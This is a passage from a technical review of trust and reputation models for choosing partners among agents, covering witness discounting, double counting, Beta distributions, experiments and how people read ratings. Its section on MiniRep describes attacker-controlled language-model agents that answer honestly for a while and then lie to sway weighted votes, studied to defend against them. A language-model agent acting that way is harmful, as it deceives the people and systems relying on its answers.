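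To judge a report, the chooser checks how its own dealings with any provider went after the same witness gave a similar report about that provider. TRAVOS sorts reports into five bins and treats those in the same bin as similar. Suppose the new report falls in the bin for scores from 0.8 to 1, and that after similar reports the chooser had nine good outcomes and one bad. These outcomes give Beta(10, 2), which has 68% of its weight in the bin, so the probability that the report is accurate is 0.68. With three good outcomes and seven bad, the probability would be close to zero. The less accurate the witness has been, the further TRAVOS then moves the reported distribution towards the uniform one.

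In Wang and colleagues' model, witnesses also lose more trust for an inaccurate report if they claimed more evidence for it. Suppose one witness reports a single failure and another reports 100 failures, and the provider then does ten jobs, all of them well. Both witnesses implied that the provider was bad, but the first report has a certainty of only 0.25 and the second has a certainty of over 0.9. The chooser multiplies the penalty for an inaccurate report by the report's certainty, so the second witness loses much more trust. If both had sent raw success ratios, the chooser would have received two zeros and had no reason to treat the witnesses differently.

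Discounting wastes information when a witness is wrong in a consistent way. A witness that always calls good providers bad and bad ones good is as informative as an honest one, once the chooser notices the pattern. In *An Efficient and Versatile Approach to Trust and Reputation*, Teacy, Luck and colleagues give the milder example of a reviewer who consistently awards three stars where the chooser would award five.

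Two models, BLADE and HABIT, learn how each witness's past reports relate statistically to the chooser's own experience of the same providers, and use that relationship to interpret new reports. In a much simplified version, suppose a witness called ten providers bad, and the chooser found nine of them good. TRAVOS would give this witness's next report of a bad provider almost no weight, whereas learning from the past reports, with a uniform prior, gives that provider a 10/12, or 83%, chance of being good.

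HABIT does this in two layers. The lower layer models each witness's reports, and the upper layer models how those reports correlate with how providers actually behave towards the chooser. Because the upper layer uses whatever correlation it finds, the witness and the chooser don't have to describe behaviour in the same terms. BLADE also allows different terms, but Teacy and colleagues point out that it handles only discrete ratings, whereas HABIT can also use continuous measurements such as response times.

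Neither model can use reports from a witness that lies at random, so Taylor and colleagues' general formula reinterprets each report and also keeps a weight for unpredictable witnesses. Learning the relationship also requires a fair number of providers that both the chooser and the witness have dealt with. A chooser most needs advice when it has just entered a market, but that is also when it is least likely to have dealt with the same providers as the witness.

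### Counting the same evidence more than once

Pooling assumes that the reports are independent, but reports that arrive by different routes may come from the same witness. Hang and colleagues give an example in which one witness has seen 50 successes and 5 failures, and its report reaches the chooser along three paths, with beliefs of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. A second witness, with a belief of 0.9, reports 20 successes. Together, the two witnesses have seen 70 successes and 5 failures. But the beliefs for the three paths add up to 2.0, so discounting each report by its belief and adding the results counts the first witness's evidence twice. The chooser ends up with 118 successes and 10 failures, which is more evidence than the witnesses had together.

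To avoid double counting, they keep only the most trusted path to each witness, which would give 58 successes and 4 failures. The mean is 0.92 either way, because both witnesses think well of the provider. Double counting mainly makes the distribution too narrow, by about a quarter. Averaging scores would also give the repeated witness too much influence, but the result wouldn't include an estimate of its precision.

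The chooser must know where each report came from to select one path per witness. Hang and colleagues also warn of circular rumours, in which Alice trusts Charlie because Bob does, and Bob trusts Charlie because Alice does. In several systems, agents avoid this by passing on only their direct experience, which each recipient then combines for itself.

Škorić and colleagues found a related flaw in Jøsang's discounting rule. Suppose Bob runs one experiment on Monday and another on Tuesday. Alice can discount the two results separately and then combine them, or combine them first and discount the total. Her evidence and her trust in Bob are the same either way, so the answer should be too. In their numerical example, her remaining uncertainty is 0.35 if she discounts first and 0.45 if she combines first.

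The difference can be much larger. A report on the veteran's 98 jobs was worth 3.8 jobs after discounting by Jøsang's rule. If the witness had instead sent 98 reports on one job each, and the chooser had discounted each one before adding them up, they would have been worth 56 jobs. Subjective logic deals with this by requiring each link in a trust network to appear only once in the calculation. Some networks can't be written in that form, and the usual solution is to delete links until they can, which discards evidence.

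Škorić and colleagues' alternative, evidence-based subjective logic, multiplies a report's counts by a weight $g$ between 0 and 1 that depends on the chooser's opinion of the witness:

$$(r, s) \;\rightarrow\; \left( g\, r,\; g\, s \right).$$

This has the same form as Hang and colleagues' rule, in which $g$ is the belief in the witness. With $g = 0.67$, the veteran's 98 jobs count as about 65, whether the witness reports them all at once or one at a time.

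Evidence-based subjective logic also handles overlapping paths, without deleting any links. The chooser first combines everything it has heard about a witness, from all routes, into one opinion. It then turns this opinion into a single weight and multiplies the witness's own counts of successes and failures by it once. The agents along the way affect only the weight, which cannot exceed 1, so the first witness in Hang and colleagues' example could contribute at most its 50 successes and 5 failures.

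If the network contains loops, the chooser repeats the calculation until the values settle. Škorić and colleagues prove that the evidence about an agent can never exceed the total direct evidence in the network. They don't prove that the values always settle, but the values did settle in experiments on real data.

They also leave the choice of $g$ open. Using belief alone gives unknown witnesses a weight of zero, while adding part of the uncertainty gives them some weight. One version sets the weight in proportion to the witness's good record, which makes the algebra especially simple but ignores the witness's bad record.

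### The shape of second-hand evidence

The discounting rules described so far all produce a Beta distribution. Muller and Schweitzer (2013) proved in *On Beta Models with Trust Chains* that this is generally wrong. They assume that a witness reports its true record with some probability and otherwise makes one up. The chooser's distribution for the provider is then a weighted sum of Beta distributions. This sum is itself a Beta distribution only in the trivial cases where the witness always lies or always tells the truth.

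In the simplest case, a lying witness reports the right number of jobs but picks the number of successes at random. A made-up report then says nothing about the provider, so the chooser falls back on its uniform prior. The witness with eight accurate reports and two inaccurate ones has a 9/12, or 75%, chance of telling the truth this time. After its report on the veteran, the chooser's distribution is

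$$0.75 \times \text{Beta}(80, 20) \;+\; 0.25 \times \text{Beta}(1, 1) ,$$

a narrow peak around 0.80 on top of a low, flat floor. No Beta distribution has this shape. The three ways of treating the report compare as follows.

| Treatment of the report | Veteran's mean | Chance that its rate is 0.7 to 0.9 | Chance that its rate is below 0.5 | Newcomer's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jøsang's discounting | 0.70 | 42% | 15% | 0.70 |
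| Multiplying the counts by 0.67 | 0.80 | 96% | less than one in a million | 0.75 |
| Weighted sum | 0.73 | 79% | 12.5% | 0.73 |

Jøsang's rule flattens the peak, so the chooser treats a detailed and probably true report as if it were vague. Multiplying the counts removes the floor, so the chooser becomes almost certain that the veteran is good, even though the witness is wrong about a quarter of the time. The second error seems more dangerous for a chooser with a lot at stake. Scaling the counts would make more sense if an unreliable witness got individual jobs wrong or had watched only some of them closely. It doesn't suit a witness that sometimes invents the whole report.

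Evidence-based subjective logic therefore answers the objection about double counting but not this one. Škorić and colleagues mention that uncertainty about a witness could be treated as another layer of probability on top of the Beta distribution, but do not pursue this approach.

Keeping the weighted sum also lets a chooser revise how much it trusts a report later. Suppose the chooser has itself given the veteran 98 jobs, and the same witness reports three jobs, all bad. To combine its own record with the report, the chooser multiplies the two densities and rescales the result. Three failures in a row are unlikely from a provider with the veteran's record, so the chance that the report is honest drops from 75% to about 10%, and the veteran's mean stays at 0.80. If the chooser scaled the counts instead, it would add two failures and lower the mean to 0.78. Muller and Schweitzer proved that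 the order in which the chooser combines reports doesn't matter, so it can process them one at a time and get the same answer as processing them all together.

The drawback is that the distribution becomes more complex with each report. Each witness may be honest or not, so ten reports produce up to 1,024 Beta distributions with different weights, whereas an agent that scales counts always stores just two numbers.

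More fundamentally, the answer depends on how witnesses lie. If dishonest witnesses swap successes and failures, the floor in the veteran's distribution becomes a second peak at 0.20, and the mean is 0.65. If their false reports stay close to the truth, as a friend's might, the mean is nearly 0.80. Muller and Schweitzer conclude that every model of this kind assumes some lying strategy, openly or not, and they want designers to state theirs. They say that TRAVOS, CertainTrust and subjective logic all represent second-hand trust as a Beta distribution, and therefore either break the assumptions of the Beta model or don't really model chains of trust.

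For a single job, only the mean matters, and the weighted sum gives the veteran and the newcomer the same score. A designer of a market for small one-off purchases could reasonably ignore the distribution's shape and focus on weighting each witness correctly.

### What it costs to send more than a score

Sending counts takes hardly any more data than sending a score. The amount of data becomes significant only if agents forward weighted sums or attach the origin of every report to prevent double counting.

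Disclosure may be a more serious drawback. In TRAVOS, a witness reports its history of dealings with the provider. A company that reports 79 successes and 19 failures reveals that it has bought 98 translations, and a competitor that asks every month can see how fast the company's business is growing. A score of 0.80 reveals much less, but a more precise score can still reveal the count. A score of 0.8061 shows that the company has bought at least 98 translations, because no smaller number of jobs can produce a success ratio that rounds to it. A witness could instead scale down its counts and report 8 successes and 2 failures. This would hide its volume, but the chooser would give its evidence too little weight.

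Witnesses also need a reason to answer. Patel describes a proposal by Jurca and Faltings in which special broker agents buy reports from witnesses and sell them to choosers. Jurca and Faltings argue that without some payment, an agent has no reason to report, or to report truthfully. Witnesses would presumably need a higher payment for counts than for scores if they consider their trading volumes sensitive.

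Counts are also useful only if the agents agree on what to count. In Patel's model, a job succeeds if the provider meets all of the customer's expectations, including those not written in the contract. One of his examples is a contract to supply films every day for a month at a minimum frame rate. If the provider fails on one day, the whole contract counts as a failure. Another customer might count each day separately and report 29 successes and 1 failure for the same month. Pooling these counts would be meaningless, and so would averaging the corresponding scores of 0 and 0.97. The disagreement is harder to notice from the scores, because the counts show the chooser that one customer reported 1 outcome and the other reported 30, which gives it a reason to ask why.

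### Agents with different trust models

Agents from different designers often keep different kinds of records. One might use FIRE, another a Beta distribution, and a third a Dirichlet distribution over five grades. Their parameters can't be added together, so the remaining option is to sum the functions. A score is the easiest thing to exchange, provided the agents convert it to a common scale and it measures something absolute. An EigenTrust value would not work because it is meaningful only within its own network.

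Counts are a better choice when agents agree about what happened but process it differently, because each agent can then apply its own prior and its own measure of certainty. But witnesses have to send the original counts. If a witness first uses a forgetting factor to give old outcomes less weight, its counts will reflect its own assumption about how quickly providers change, and the chooser cannot undo that.

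Neither scores nor counts help much when agents want different things from a provider. A witness might rate a translator at 0.40 because most of its work arrived late, while the chooser cares only about accuracy. A chooser with enough shared experience could learn to adjust for this, as HABIT does. According to Taylor and colleagues, Koster and colleagues similarly use shared experiences to align two agents' trust models, and also provide a framework in which agents can argue about their opinions and translate them from one perspective to another. If the witness explains that the low score was for late delivery, the chooser can disregard the lateness after a single conversation.

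An argument takes more messages than a score, and both agents need a common vocabulary for reasons such as lateness. Unlike counts, an argument also reveals the witness's priorities as well as its dealings. An argument is therefore hard to justify for a cheap translation from a provider that many others have used. But it may be the only practical option when a chooser has one knowledgeable witness and no shared history to show how that witness judges.

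## Do agents that keep distributions choose better partners in experiments?

In published tests, agents that keep distributions have often outperformed their rivals, but few of these results show that the distribution itself helped. The winning agents usually also had a better way of dealing with liars, old outcomes or unfamiliar providers, and in several tests the losing agents kept distributions too.

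To test the effect of the record alone, researchers would give two agents the same evidence, prior and rules for judging witnesses. One agent would keep the evidence counts and the other only the posterior mean, and the researchers would compare how well the partners they hired did the work. For single jobs with two possible results, there should be no difference, since an agent needs only the posterior mean to choose. For repeated jobs, there may be a difference, but it would be hard to detect. In the earlier example with two documents, trying the newcomer first gained only 0.025 successes. Researchers would need about 8,000 independent runs with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, which is easy in a simulation but expensive with language models.

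### Liars among the witnesses

In 2007, Patel tested TRAVOS against the Beta Reputation System and reported that the TRAVOS models significantly outperformed similar models. But both systems add up reported successes and failures and turn them into a Beta distribution, so the test compared how they handle suspicious reports, which is where they differ.

TRAVOS compares each witness's earlier reports with what the chooser later experienced. Other methods, including a filter by Whitby and others, compare the reports with one another and treat outliers as inaccurate. Suppose one honest witness reports 7 successes and 2 failures, another reports 4 and 2, and a liar reports 4 and 75. Dropping the outlier leaves 11 successes and 4 failures, a mean of 0.71. But if two of the three witnesses report 4 and 75, the honest report is the outlier, and dropping it leaves a mean of 0.06. TRAVOS can still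 detect the liars if the chooser has enough experience of their earlier reports.

Patel also compared TRAVOS with an extension, TRAVOS-R, which learns whether a witness competes or cooperates with the provider and corrects the witness's reports accordingly. The simulations varied the share of accurate witnesses from 0% to 100% and the amount of past experience available. TRAVOS overtook TRAVOS-R as choosers gained experience of the witnesses' reports, but when most witnesses were biased, TRAVOS-R stayed ahead no matter how much of this experience choosers had. Both versions use the Beta distribution, so this comparison also tests how agents judge witnesses.

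An agent that received only scores could judge its witnesses much as TRAVOS does, by checking each score against later outcomes and moving the scores of unreliable witnesses towards 0.5. Comparing TRAVOS with that agent would have shown more about the value of a distribution.

### Same beliefs, different decisions

In 2008, Teacy, Chalkiadakis and colleagues entered two agents with the same beliefs in the Agent Reputation and Trust testbed, where agents buy opinions about paintings. The agent that took the value of information into account outperformed all previous finalists, while the one that considered only its next payoff did much worse.

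The second agent had a distribution but made little use of its width, so it probably chose much as an agent with only averages would have. This makes the test the best evidence from these competitions that the extra information can help. The test also shows that an agent gains little from storing a distribution if its decision rule uses little of it.

A useful third competitor would have been an agent that kept only averages but bought every tenth opinion from a random source. Such an agent would also explore, but without keeping a distribution.

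### Providers that change

In 2011, Wang, Hang and Singh tested their trust model in simulations and on data from Amazon Marketplace. In this model, the chooser discounts old evidence according to how well it predicted recent outcomes. In the simulations, the model gave accurate estimates for agents that changed their behaviour often.

These tests mainly concern how an agent updates its record. Scalar models can also discount old outcomes, and whether their method works better depends on how often providers change. If a scalar agent keeps a moving average that gives the latest outcome a weight of 15%, one failure lowers both the veteran and the newcomer from 0.80 to 0.68. An agent that keeps undiscounted counts lowers the newcomer to 0.67 but the veteran only to 0.79. The counts give the better estimate if the veteran's failure was a one-off, but the moving average does if the veteran has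 just switched to worse translation software. A designer of simulations can therefore favour either agent by choosing how often providers change.

Real ratings remove that choice, but a marketplace's log covers only the sales that took place. Researchers can use it to check whether a model predicts a seller's next rating, but they can't use it to measure directly how much better off a buyer would have been with another seller.

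### HABIT and BLADE

In 2012, Teacy and colleagues asked five simulated agents to estimate how useful a provider would be to a chooser that had never hired it. Three agents used versions of HABIT, one used BLADE, and one relied only on its prior. All five received the same information about a set of training providers and, in most tests, one witness's reports on those providers and on the provider they were assessing. The researchers typically repeated each condition 300 to 2,000 times with new providers.

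HABIT was up to twice as accurate as BLADE, measured by the average size of the error. Both models used Dirichlet distributions and would have handled direct experience of a provider identically, so this comparison also doesn't show whether keeping a distribution helps.

From a witness's past reports, BLADE learns how the witness's individual outcomes relate to the chooser's, while HABIT learns how the underlying success rates relate. If a provider succeeds half the time and a truthful witness reports exactly that, the chooser's and the witness's successes still fall on different jobs. BLADE therefore finds no pattern and cannot tell an erratic provider from a witness that reports at random. HABIT compares two rates of about 0.5 and counts the report as accurate. It also gives less weight to a report based on only a few jobs.

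This is a reason to separate uncertainty about a provider's rate from how much its work varies. But HABIT and BLADE differ in the whole structure of their witness models, so the factor of two doesn't measure how much that separation helps.

With a perfectly reliable witness, every version of HABIT did at least as well as BLADE, and HABIT's lead grew with the amount of evidence. When half of the witness's observations were random, HABIT needed more evidence to improve, while BLADE did no better than the agent that ignored all evidence.

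When the witness's reports were entirely random, one version of HABIT did worse than it would have by ignoring them. The chooser had only seven direct observations of each training provider, while the witness claimed 148 observations of the provider in question. This version started with a weak prior about witnesses, so it trusted the report. A version with a more sceptical prior avoided the mistake, and so did the first version once it had more evidence about more providers. An agent that accepts evidence counts from others can be misled by a false count as well as by a false success rate.

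Another test had no witnesses, and the agents could learn only from the chooser's experience with other members of the provider's group. HABIT improved on its prior when the members behaved alike, and did no worse than the prior when they didn't. BLADE gained nothing, because it doesn't use information about groups.

The simulated providers suited both models because Teacy and colleagues drew each provider's behaviour from Dirichlet distributions and kept it fixed. For a more realistic test, they measured the response times of 50 news websites once a minute for three to four days, using three computers on the University of Southampton's network and one on a rural connection in Ireland. Very long delays were more common than the log-normal distribution used in this version of HABIT would predict, but HABIT still worked. Its error fell almost to zero when it had reports from a computer on the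 chooser's own network. Reports from Ireland helped less, and knowing only how other sites behaved helped least.

The near-zero error is less impressive because most sites' response times varied little and computers on the same network recorded similar times. The test compared HABIT only with an agent that ignored the evidence. An agent that just averaged the reported times would probably have done well too.

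All of these tests measured errors in estimates, but a model with smaller errors can still choose worse partners. Suppose two providers have true success rates of 0.80 and 0.75. One model estimates them at 0.90 and 0.85, an average error of 0.10, and picks the better provider. Another estimates them at 0.77 and 0.78 and picks the worse one, although its average error is 0.03. The website data would have allowed a direct test of choice, because all 50 sites answered requests throughout the same period. The researchers could have let each agent pick a site every minute and added up its waiting times.

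### Three experts and five trials

Some recent systems use reputation to decide how much weight to give the judgments of language-model agents. *MDForge* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes programs for simulating how molecules bind. Three other agents, each an expert on one part of the simulation, review every program before and after it runs. The system weights their verdicts by confidence and reputation.

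Each expert starts with a Beta(1, 1) distribution. If its verdict before the run matches the panel's verdict afterwards, the first parameter increases by one. Otherwise, the second does. By default, the expert's weight is the posterior mean. The paper describes a Thompson sampling variant that draws each weight at random from the expert's distribution, but reports results only for the default, so MDForge provides no evidence on whether using the full distribution works better.

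The one relevant comparison is between reputation weights and equal weights. The researchers measured how well each system ranked molecules by binding strength, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Over five trials with one type of host molecule, reputation weights averaged 0.40 and equal weights 0.33. The ranking covered ten molecules, or 45 pairs, so the gap amounts to one or two more correctly ordered pairs. The researchers describe reputation as a stabilising component and credit most of the system's success to its detailed feedback.

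Thompson sampling, which ranks partners by a random draw from each one's trust distribution, would probably not have helped in MDForge. It is useful when an agent learns only about the partners it picks, because the draws sometimes lead it to try partners it knows little about. In MDForge, all three experts give a verdict in every trial, so the system learns equally about each of them whatever their weights. Random draws would only add noise to the ranking. If one expert had agreed with the panel in four of five trials and another in only two, the draws would rank the second expert higher about 12% of the time.

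The experts' records are also only an indirect measure of accuracy, because they track how often each expert agrees with the panel's final verdict. The same three experts produce that verdict, so an expert who is right when the other two are wrong can lose reputation for it. A distribution over an expert's agreement rate would describe the uncertainty about that rate, which may differ from how often the expert is right.

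### Weighting votes by reputation

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of reputation in a much larger test. Ten language-model agents answered the same question, and the system combined their answers into one. Attackers controlled three of the ten. The method was designed for debates, but in the main tests the agents did not see or revise one another's answers. The researchers stored the answers and replayed the same ones for every method.

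The experiments used 100 tasks from each of three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval Pro (programming) and GoEmotions (labelling emotions in text). They combined seven types of attack, four mixes of agents and four ways of choosing which agents to corrupt, for 112 attack conditions per benchmark. After each task, a small language model estimated the quality of every answer, and the reputation methods updated their records. For the next task, the methods generally picked the seven agents with the best records and weighted those agents' votes.

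The plain historical score is a moving average of estimated quality. Beta reputation adds the same kind of feedback to two counts. TrueSkill, originally a rating system for online games, estimates each player's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. MiniRep, the researchers' own method, also checks the current answers before combining them. The percentages of correct answers were as follows:

| Method | MATH, no attack | MATH, attacked | HumanEval Pro, attacked | GoEmotions, attacked |
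|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 59.25 | 43.75 | 51.75 | 10.71 |
| Plain historical score | 54.75 | 53.85 | 74.69 | 19.04 |
| Beta reputation | 55.25 | 54.37 | 73.87 | 19.59 |
| TrueSkill | 51.75 | 48.56 | 71.01 | 17.79 |
| EigenTrust | 56.00 | 42.01 | 77.92 | 12.42 |
| MiniRep | 66.75 | 61.95 | 78.15 | 21.16 |

On MATH under attack, Beta reputation did half a percentage point better than the plain score, and on HumanEval Pro it did worse by slightly more than that. Zhang and colleagues present their results as descriptive, without tests of statistical significance. Every condition for a benchmark uses the same 100 tasks, so differences this small are effectively ties.

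Even a larger gap would not have shown that distributions are better, because the Beta method used only the posterior mean as its weight. That made it a second scalar score, one that gives older answers more weight than the moving average does. If an attacker's answers have an estimated quality of 0.8 for 30 tasks and then 0.2, the moving average falls to 0.47 after five bad answers, while the Beta mean is still 0.70.

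TrueSkill was the only one of these methods whose weights used uncertainty, and it did worse than the plain score on all three benchmarks. It subtracts three standard deviations from the estimated skill and puts the result through an exponential function. A lead of ten points gives an agent 11 times the weight, whereas Beta means of 0.90 and 0.60 give weights that differ by a factor of 1.5. Three attackers with equal scores can outvote four honest agents with equal scores if they have a TrueSkill lead of just 1.2 points, on a scale where a new agent's standard deviation is 8.3. TrueSkill's poor result may therefore come more from these steep weights than from its use of uncertainty.

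Uncertainty was also unlikely to affect the results, because all ten agents answered every task. Their records were about equally long, unlike those of the veteran and the newcomer, so TrueSkill probably subtracted a similar amount from each agent's score.

EigenTrust also lost its main feature, which is weighting reports by the reputation of the agents that make them. The small language model supplied all the feedback, so all agents had the same opinion of any given agent, and the weights depended only on each agent's good feedback minus its bad feedback. If the bad outweighs the good for every agent, all the scores become zero and the weights become equal. This may explain why EigenTrust did about as well on MATH under attack as seven agents picked at random, which scored 43.48%, yet was the best of the methods compared with MiniRep on HumanEval Pro.

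### Checking the current answer

MiniRep's lead of more than seven points on MATH under attack is much larger than the gap between Beta reputation and the plain score. Its main advantage is that it uses information about the current task, because the small language model assesses each answer before the vote. The other methods use these assessments only afterwards. MiniRep also limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same underlying model, and it can block up to three suspicious answers per task, which matches the number of agents the attackers controlled.

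An agent may answer honestly for 30 tasks and then start to lie. When it first lies, neither its trust score nor its reliability distribution reflects the change, but checking the answer may reveal the lie.

The records of past behaviour were better at keeping attackers out of the group of seven. On MATH, at least one malicious answer got in on 31% of attacked tasks with Beta reputation and 51% with MiniRep. But when one did get in, it matched the final answer 41% of the time with Beta reputation and 26% with MiniRep.

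Much of MiniRep's lead over Beta reputation was unrelated to attacks, since it was already 11.5 points ahead on MATH when every agent was honest. Attacks then lowered MiniRep's score by 4.8 points and Beta reputation's by only 0.9. Among honest agents, weighting votes by past performance did not help. Equal votes scored 59.25% and seven randomly picked agents scored 56.25%, both better than Beta reputation. Past records were useful mainly as protection against attacks, which lowered the equal-vote score by 15.5 points.

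MiniRep's advantage also depended on how strong the agents were. It had the highest MATH score in all 28 attack conditions when seven agents were strong and three were weak, but in only 10 of 28 when all were weak. On HumanEval Pro, it led EigenTrust by only 0.2 points on average. On a second GoEmotions measure, which gives partial credit for overlapping labels, Beta reputation scored 34.87 and MiniRep 33.94. The GoEmotions comparison is less direct because MiniRep combined the agents' labels by a different rule.

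The researchers had trained the model that checks answers on five of the seven attack types, so a marketplace whose attackers invent new methods might benefit less. Checking may also be harder outside a benchmark. For example, a buyer who can't read the target language can't easily verify a translation. Even a good automatic check adds cost to every job.

### When an agent learns only about the partners it hires

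A reliability distribution should help most when an agent's choice of partner also determines what it will know next time. For example, an agent that hires one translator usually learns nothing about the others. Neither MDForge nor MiniRep tests this situation, because both systems receive work from every agent on every task.

Choi and colleagues' experiment, in which language models delegated questions to peers, did have this feature. But the models were beaten by an algorithm that adds a bonus for peers it has rarely tried. Both had much the same information, so the difference came from how they used it.

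A more direct comparison would run that algorithm against a copy that sees only the average scores and explores at random. The researchers could then separately add newcomers, change the providers' behaviour partway through, and replace some witnesses with liars. The agent with the counts should choose better when there are only a few jobs per provider, because it can tell which averages are unreliable. After hundreds of jobs per provider, both agents should hire the same provider if behaviour is stable.

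## Which form can people and language models read and explain?

Evidence counts can improve a choice only if the reader knows how to use them. The reader may be a person who approves a buying agent's purchases, or a language model that checks a provider's record before hiring it. Researchers have studied both kinds of reader, but mostly with star ratings, reputation scores and written reasons, and rarely with a Beta distribution.

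### Turning a score into reasons

In *Explaining reputation assessments*, Ingrid Nunes and colleagues present algorithms that explain in words why one provider has a higher reputation score than another. The algorithms work with any model whose score is a weighted average or can be broken down into one. The researchers applied them to FIRE, which averages ratings from several sources, and TRAVOS, which adds up good and bad outcomes in a Beta distribution.

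An explanation starts with the decisive criteria. One of the paper's examples compares two providers, B and D, as follows.

| Criterion | Client's weight | B | D | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.12 in favour of B |
| Timeliness | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.11 in favour of D |
| Cost | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.06 in favour of B |

B scores 0.64 overall and D scores 0.58. The algorithm finds the smallest set of B's advantages that outweighs D's advantages. Quality alone is enough, since B's advantage in quality is 0.12 and D's advantages total 0.11, so the explanation is that B has a better reputation "mainly due to quality". If B were better on every criterion, the algorithm would instead list the criteria whose weighted difference exceeds the average weight times the average difference.

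This explanation is correct, but it omits D's large lead on timeliness. D would rank first if the client gave timeliness a weight of 0.50 and quality 0.30, so the omission matters if the client only guessed its weights.

The algorithm then checks whether the result depends on whose ratings count most. On timeliness, the client's own ratings average 0.55 for B and 0.20 for a third provider, E, while witnesses' ratings average 0.70 for B and 1.00 for E. The client gives its own ratings a weight of 0.75 and witnesses' ratings a weight of 0.25, so B leads by 0.59 to 0.40. Swapping the two weights would put E ahead by 0.80 to 0.66. The algorithm therefore adds to the explanation that witnesses prefer E, but that the client's own experience is more important.

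Other sentences are specific to one trust model. For FIRE, the algorithm recalculates the scores with old and new ratings weighted equally. If that reverses the ranking, the explanation adds that the lower-ranked provider has better ratings on average but the higher-ranked one has had better ratings recently. For TRAVOS, the algorithm checks whether the client's confidence in its own experience of either provider is below a threshold. If it is, and witnesses prefer the higher-ranked provider, the explanation includes both facts.

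The sentence about low confidence comes closest to what a reader could learn from a reliability distribution. But its template refers to limited dealings with "either" provider, so a client with 98 jobs from the veteran and three from the newcomer would not learn from it which record is short. The algorithms also explain only differences between scores, and there would be none here because the veteran and the newcomer both have a posterior mean of 0.80.

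### Thirty students and ten rankings

Nunes and colleagues tested the explanations on 30 computer science students in Brazil, 29 of them men. Each student first rated 15 simulated deliveries on criteria such as price, timeliness and quality of service. The researchers used these ratings, along with those of other students, to calculate FIRE and TRAVOS scores for ten imaginary delivery companies. The companies changed their behaviour halfway through the 15 deliveries.

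Each student then saw ten rankings of three companies. The software chose at random whether each ranking came from FIRE or TRAVOS, and whether it came with a table of scores or a written explanation. The student answered on a seven-point scale whether they would have ranked the companies the same way. Next, the student saw each company's true delivery times, price and probabilities of outcomes such as a lost package, and answered again. A smaller difference between the two answers meant that the first display had informed the student better.

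The true probabilities are an outcome distribution, so the study measured how well scores and written reasons can replace an outcome distribution. It didn't test a reliability distribution or a score shown with a count. The average differences between the two answers were as follows.

| Display | All rankings | Student finally agreed | Student finally disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE, scores | 1.75 | 0.87 | 2.93 |
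| FIRE, arguments | 1.81 | 1.00 | 3.15 |
| TRAVOS, scores | 1.97 | 1.05 | 3.42 |
| TRAVOS, arguments | 1.80 | 1.18 | 2.47 |

The paper reports no significant difference among the four overall averages, but the printed test result, a statistic of 13.7 with a p-value of 0.94, contains an error. With four groups, a statistic of 13.7 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.003, which would indicate a clear difference, and a p-value of 0.94 corresponds to a statistic of about 0.4. The p-value is probably correct. The averages differ by at most 0.22 points, while individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.6, and an analysis of variance based on these figures gives a p-value of roughly 0.9.

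The study therefore gives no reason to prefer either display, but it is too small to show that they are equally good. For TRAVOS, the data are compatible with anything from an advantage of 0.4 points for scores to one of 0.7 points for arguments. That range is probably too narrow, because its calculation assumes that ten answers from the same student are independent. These results are too weak to support Nunes and colleagues' conclusion that readers don't need the information the arguments leave out.

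The last column of the table is more worrying. After seeing the true probabilities, students disagreed with about 40% of the rankings, and in most of those cases they had not disagreed before. The researchers conclude that three of the four displays persuaded students to accept the ranking. The exception was TRAVOS with arguments, where students had already disagreed in 35% of those cases. Some persuasion was inevitable because the scores and arguments came from the same calculation as the ranking, so they contained little evidence against it.

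Nunes and colleagues suggest that the TRAVOS arguments were less persuasive because they showed how much weight the model gave to witnesses. Students might disagree with that weight, whereas in FIRE they had set the weights themselves. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it only after seeing the results.

The students preferred the scores to the arguments, rating them higher on seven-point scales for transparency (6.17 versus 4.83) and trustworthiness (5.73 versus 3.70). Five students wrote that text could persuade them but scores could not, although the scores had persuaded them too. Another found it hard to interpret small differences in scores, such as 0.002 in reliability.

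One of the study's screenshots shows a company called ConfLate in first place with a score of 0.508, ahead of Best Price and ConcurSer with 0.500 each. Best Price and ConcurSer have 0.500 on every criterion, which is what TRAVOS gives a company without any ratings. ConfLate's scores on the five criteria are all 0.333, 0.500 or 0.667, the values TRAVOS gives after one bad rating, no rating or one good rating. The ranking was probably based on a single delivery. According to the true probabilities, Best Price lost 30% of packages and damaged the product in another 30%, while ConcurSer delivered 70% in perfect condition. The students could not have known this from the scores, but they could have seen from the number of ratings that the tie meant very little.

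### How people read ratings

Shoppers may overlook the number of ratings even when a site shows it. In *Navigating by the Stars*, De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016) compared user ratings of 1,272 products with test scores from the magazine Consumer Reports and found little agreement. Many of the averages came from too few ratings to be informative. In their experiments, people relied heavily on the average rating when judging quality, and about as much when it came from a few ratings as when it came from many.

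Someone who reads ratings this way would prefer the newcomer's perfect average to the veteran's 79 successes out of 98, even when both counts are shown. A posterior mean prevents this mistake, but it doesn't help a reader decide whether a trial job is worthwhile.

A full histogram has a different problem. In *Seeing Stars*, Fisher, Newman and Dhar (2018) found that people tend to sort the star ratings in a histogram into good and bad, and don't distinguish enough between four stars and five, or between one and two. They call this a binary bias. Suppose two translators each have 100 ratings. The first has 40 five-star and 40 four-star ratings, and the second has 70 and 10. Both have ten two-star and ten one-star ratings. Their averages are 3.9 and 4.2, but a reader with a strong binary bias would see 80 good ratings and 20 bad ones for each. The second translator is far better for a customer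 who can use only five-star work.

People can use a distribution well when the display suits the decision. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) had people decide when to leave for a bus, with real money at stake. A quantile dotplot shows a distribution as dots, each representing an equally likely outcome. With 50 dots, a person who will accept a 10% risk of missing the bus can count five dots from the left and arrive at the stop by the time the fifth dot marks. People who saw these plots earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, five percentage points more than those who saw only a single predicted time. Written statements of probability worked less well than the plots.

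A 20-dot plot of the newcomer's reliability distribution would have one dot below a success rate of 0.5 and seven above 0.9. All 20 of the veteran's dots would lie between about 0.71 and 0.88. A reader could see at once that the chooser knows much less about the newcomer.

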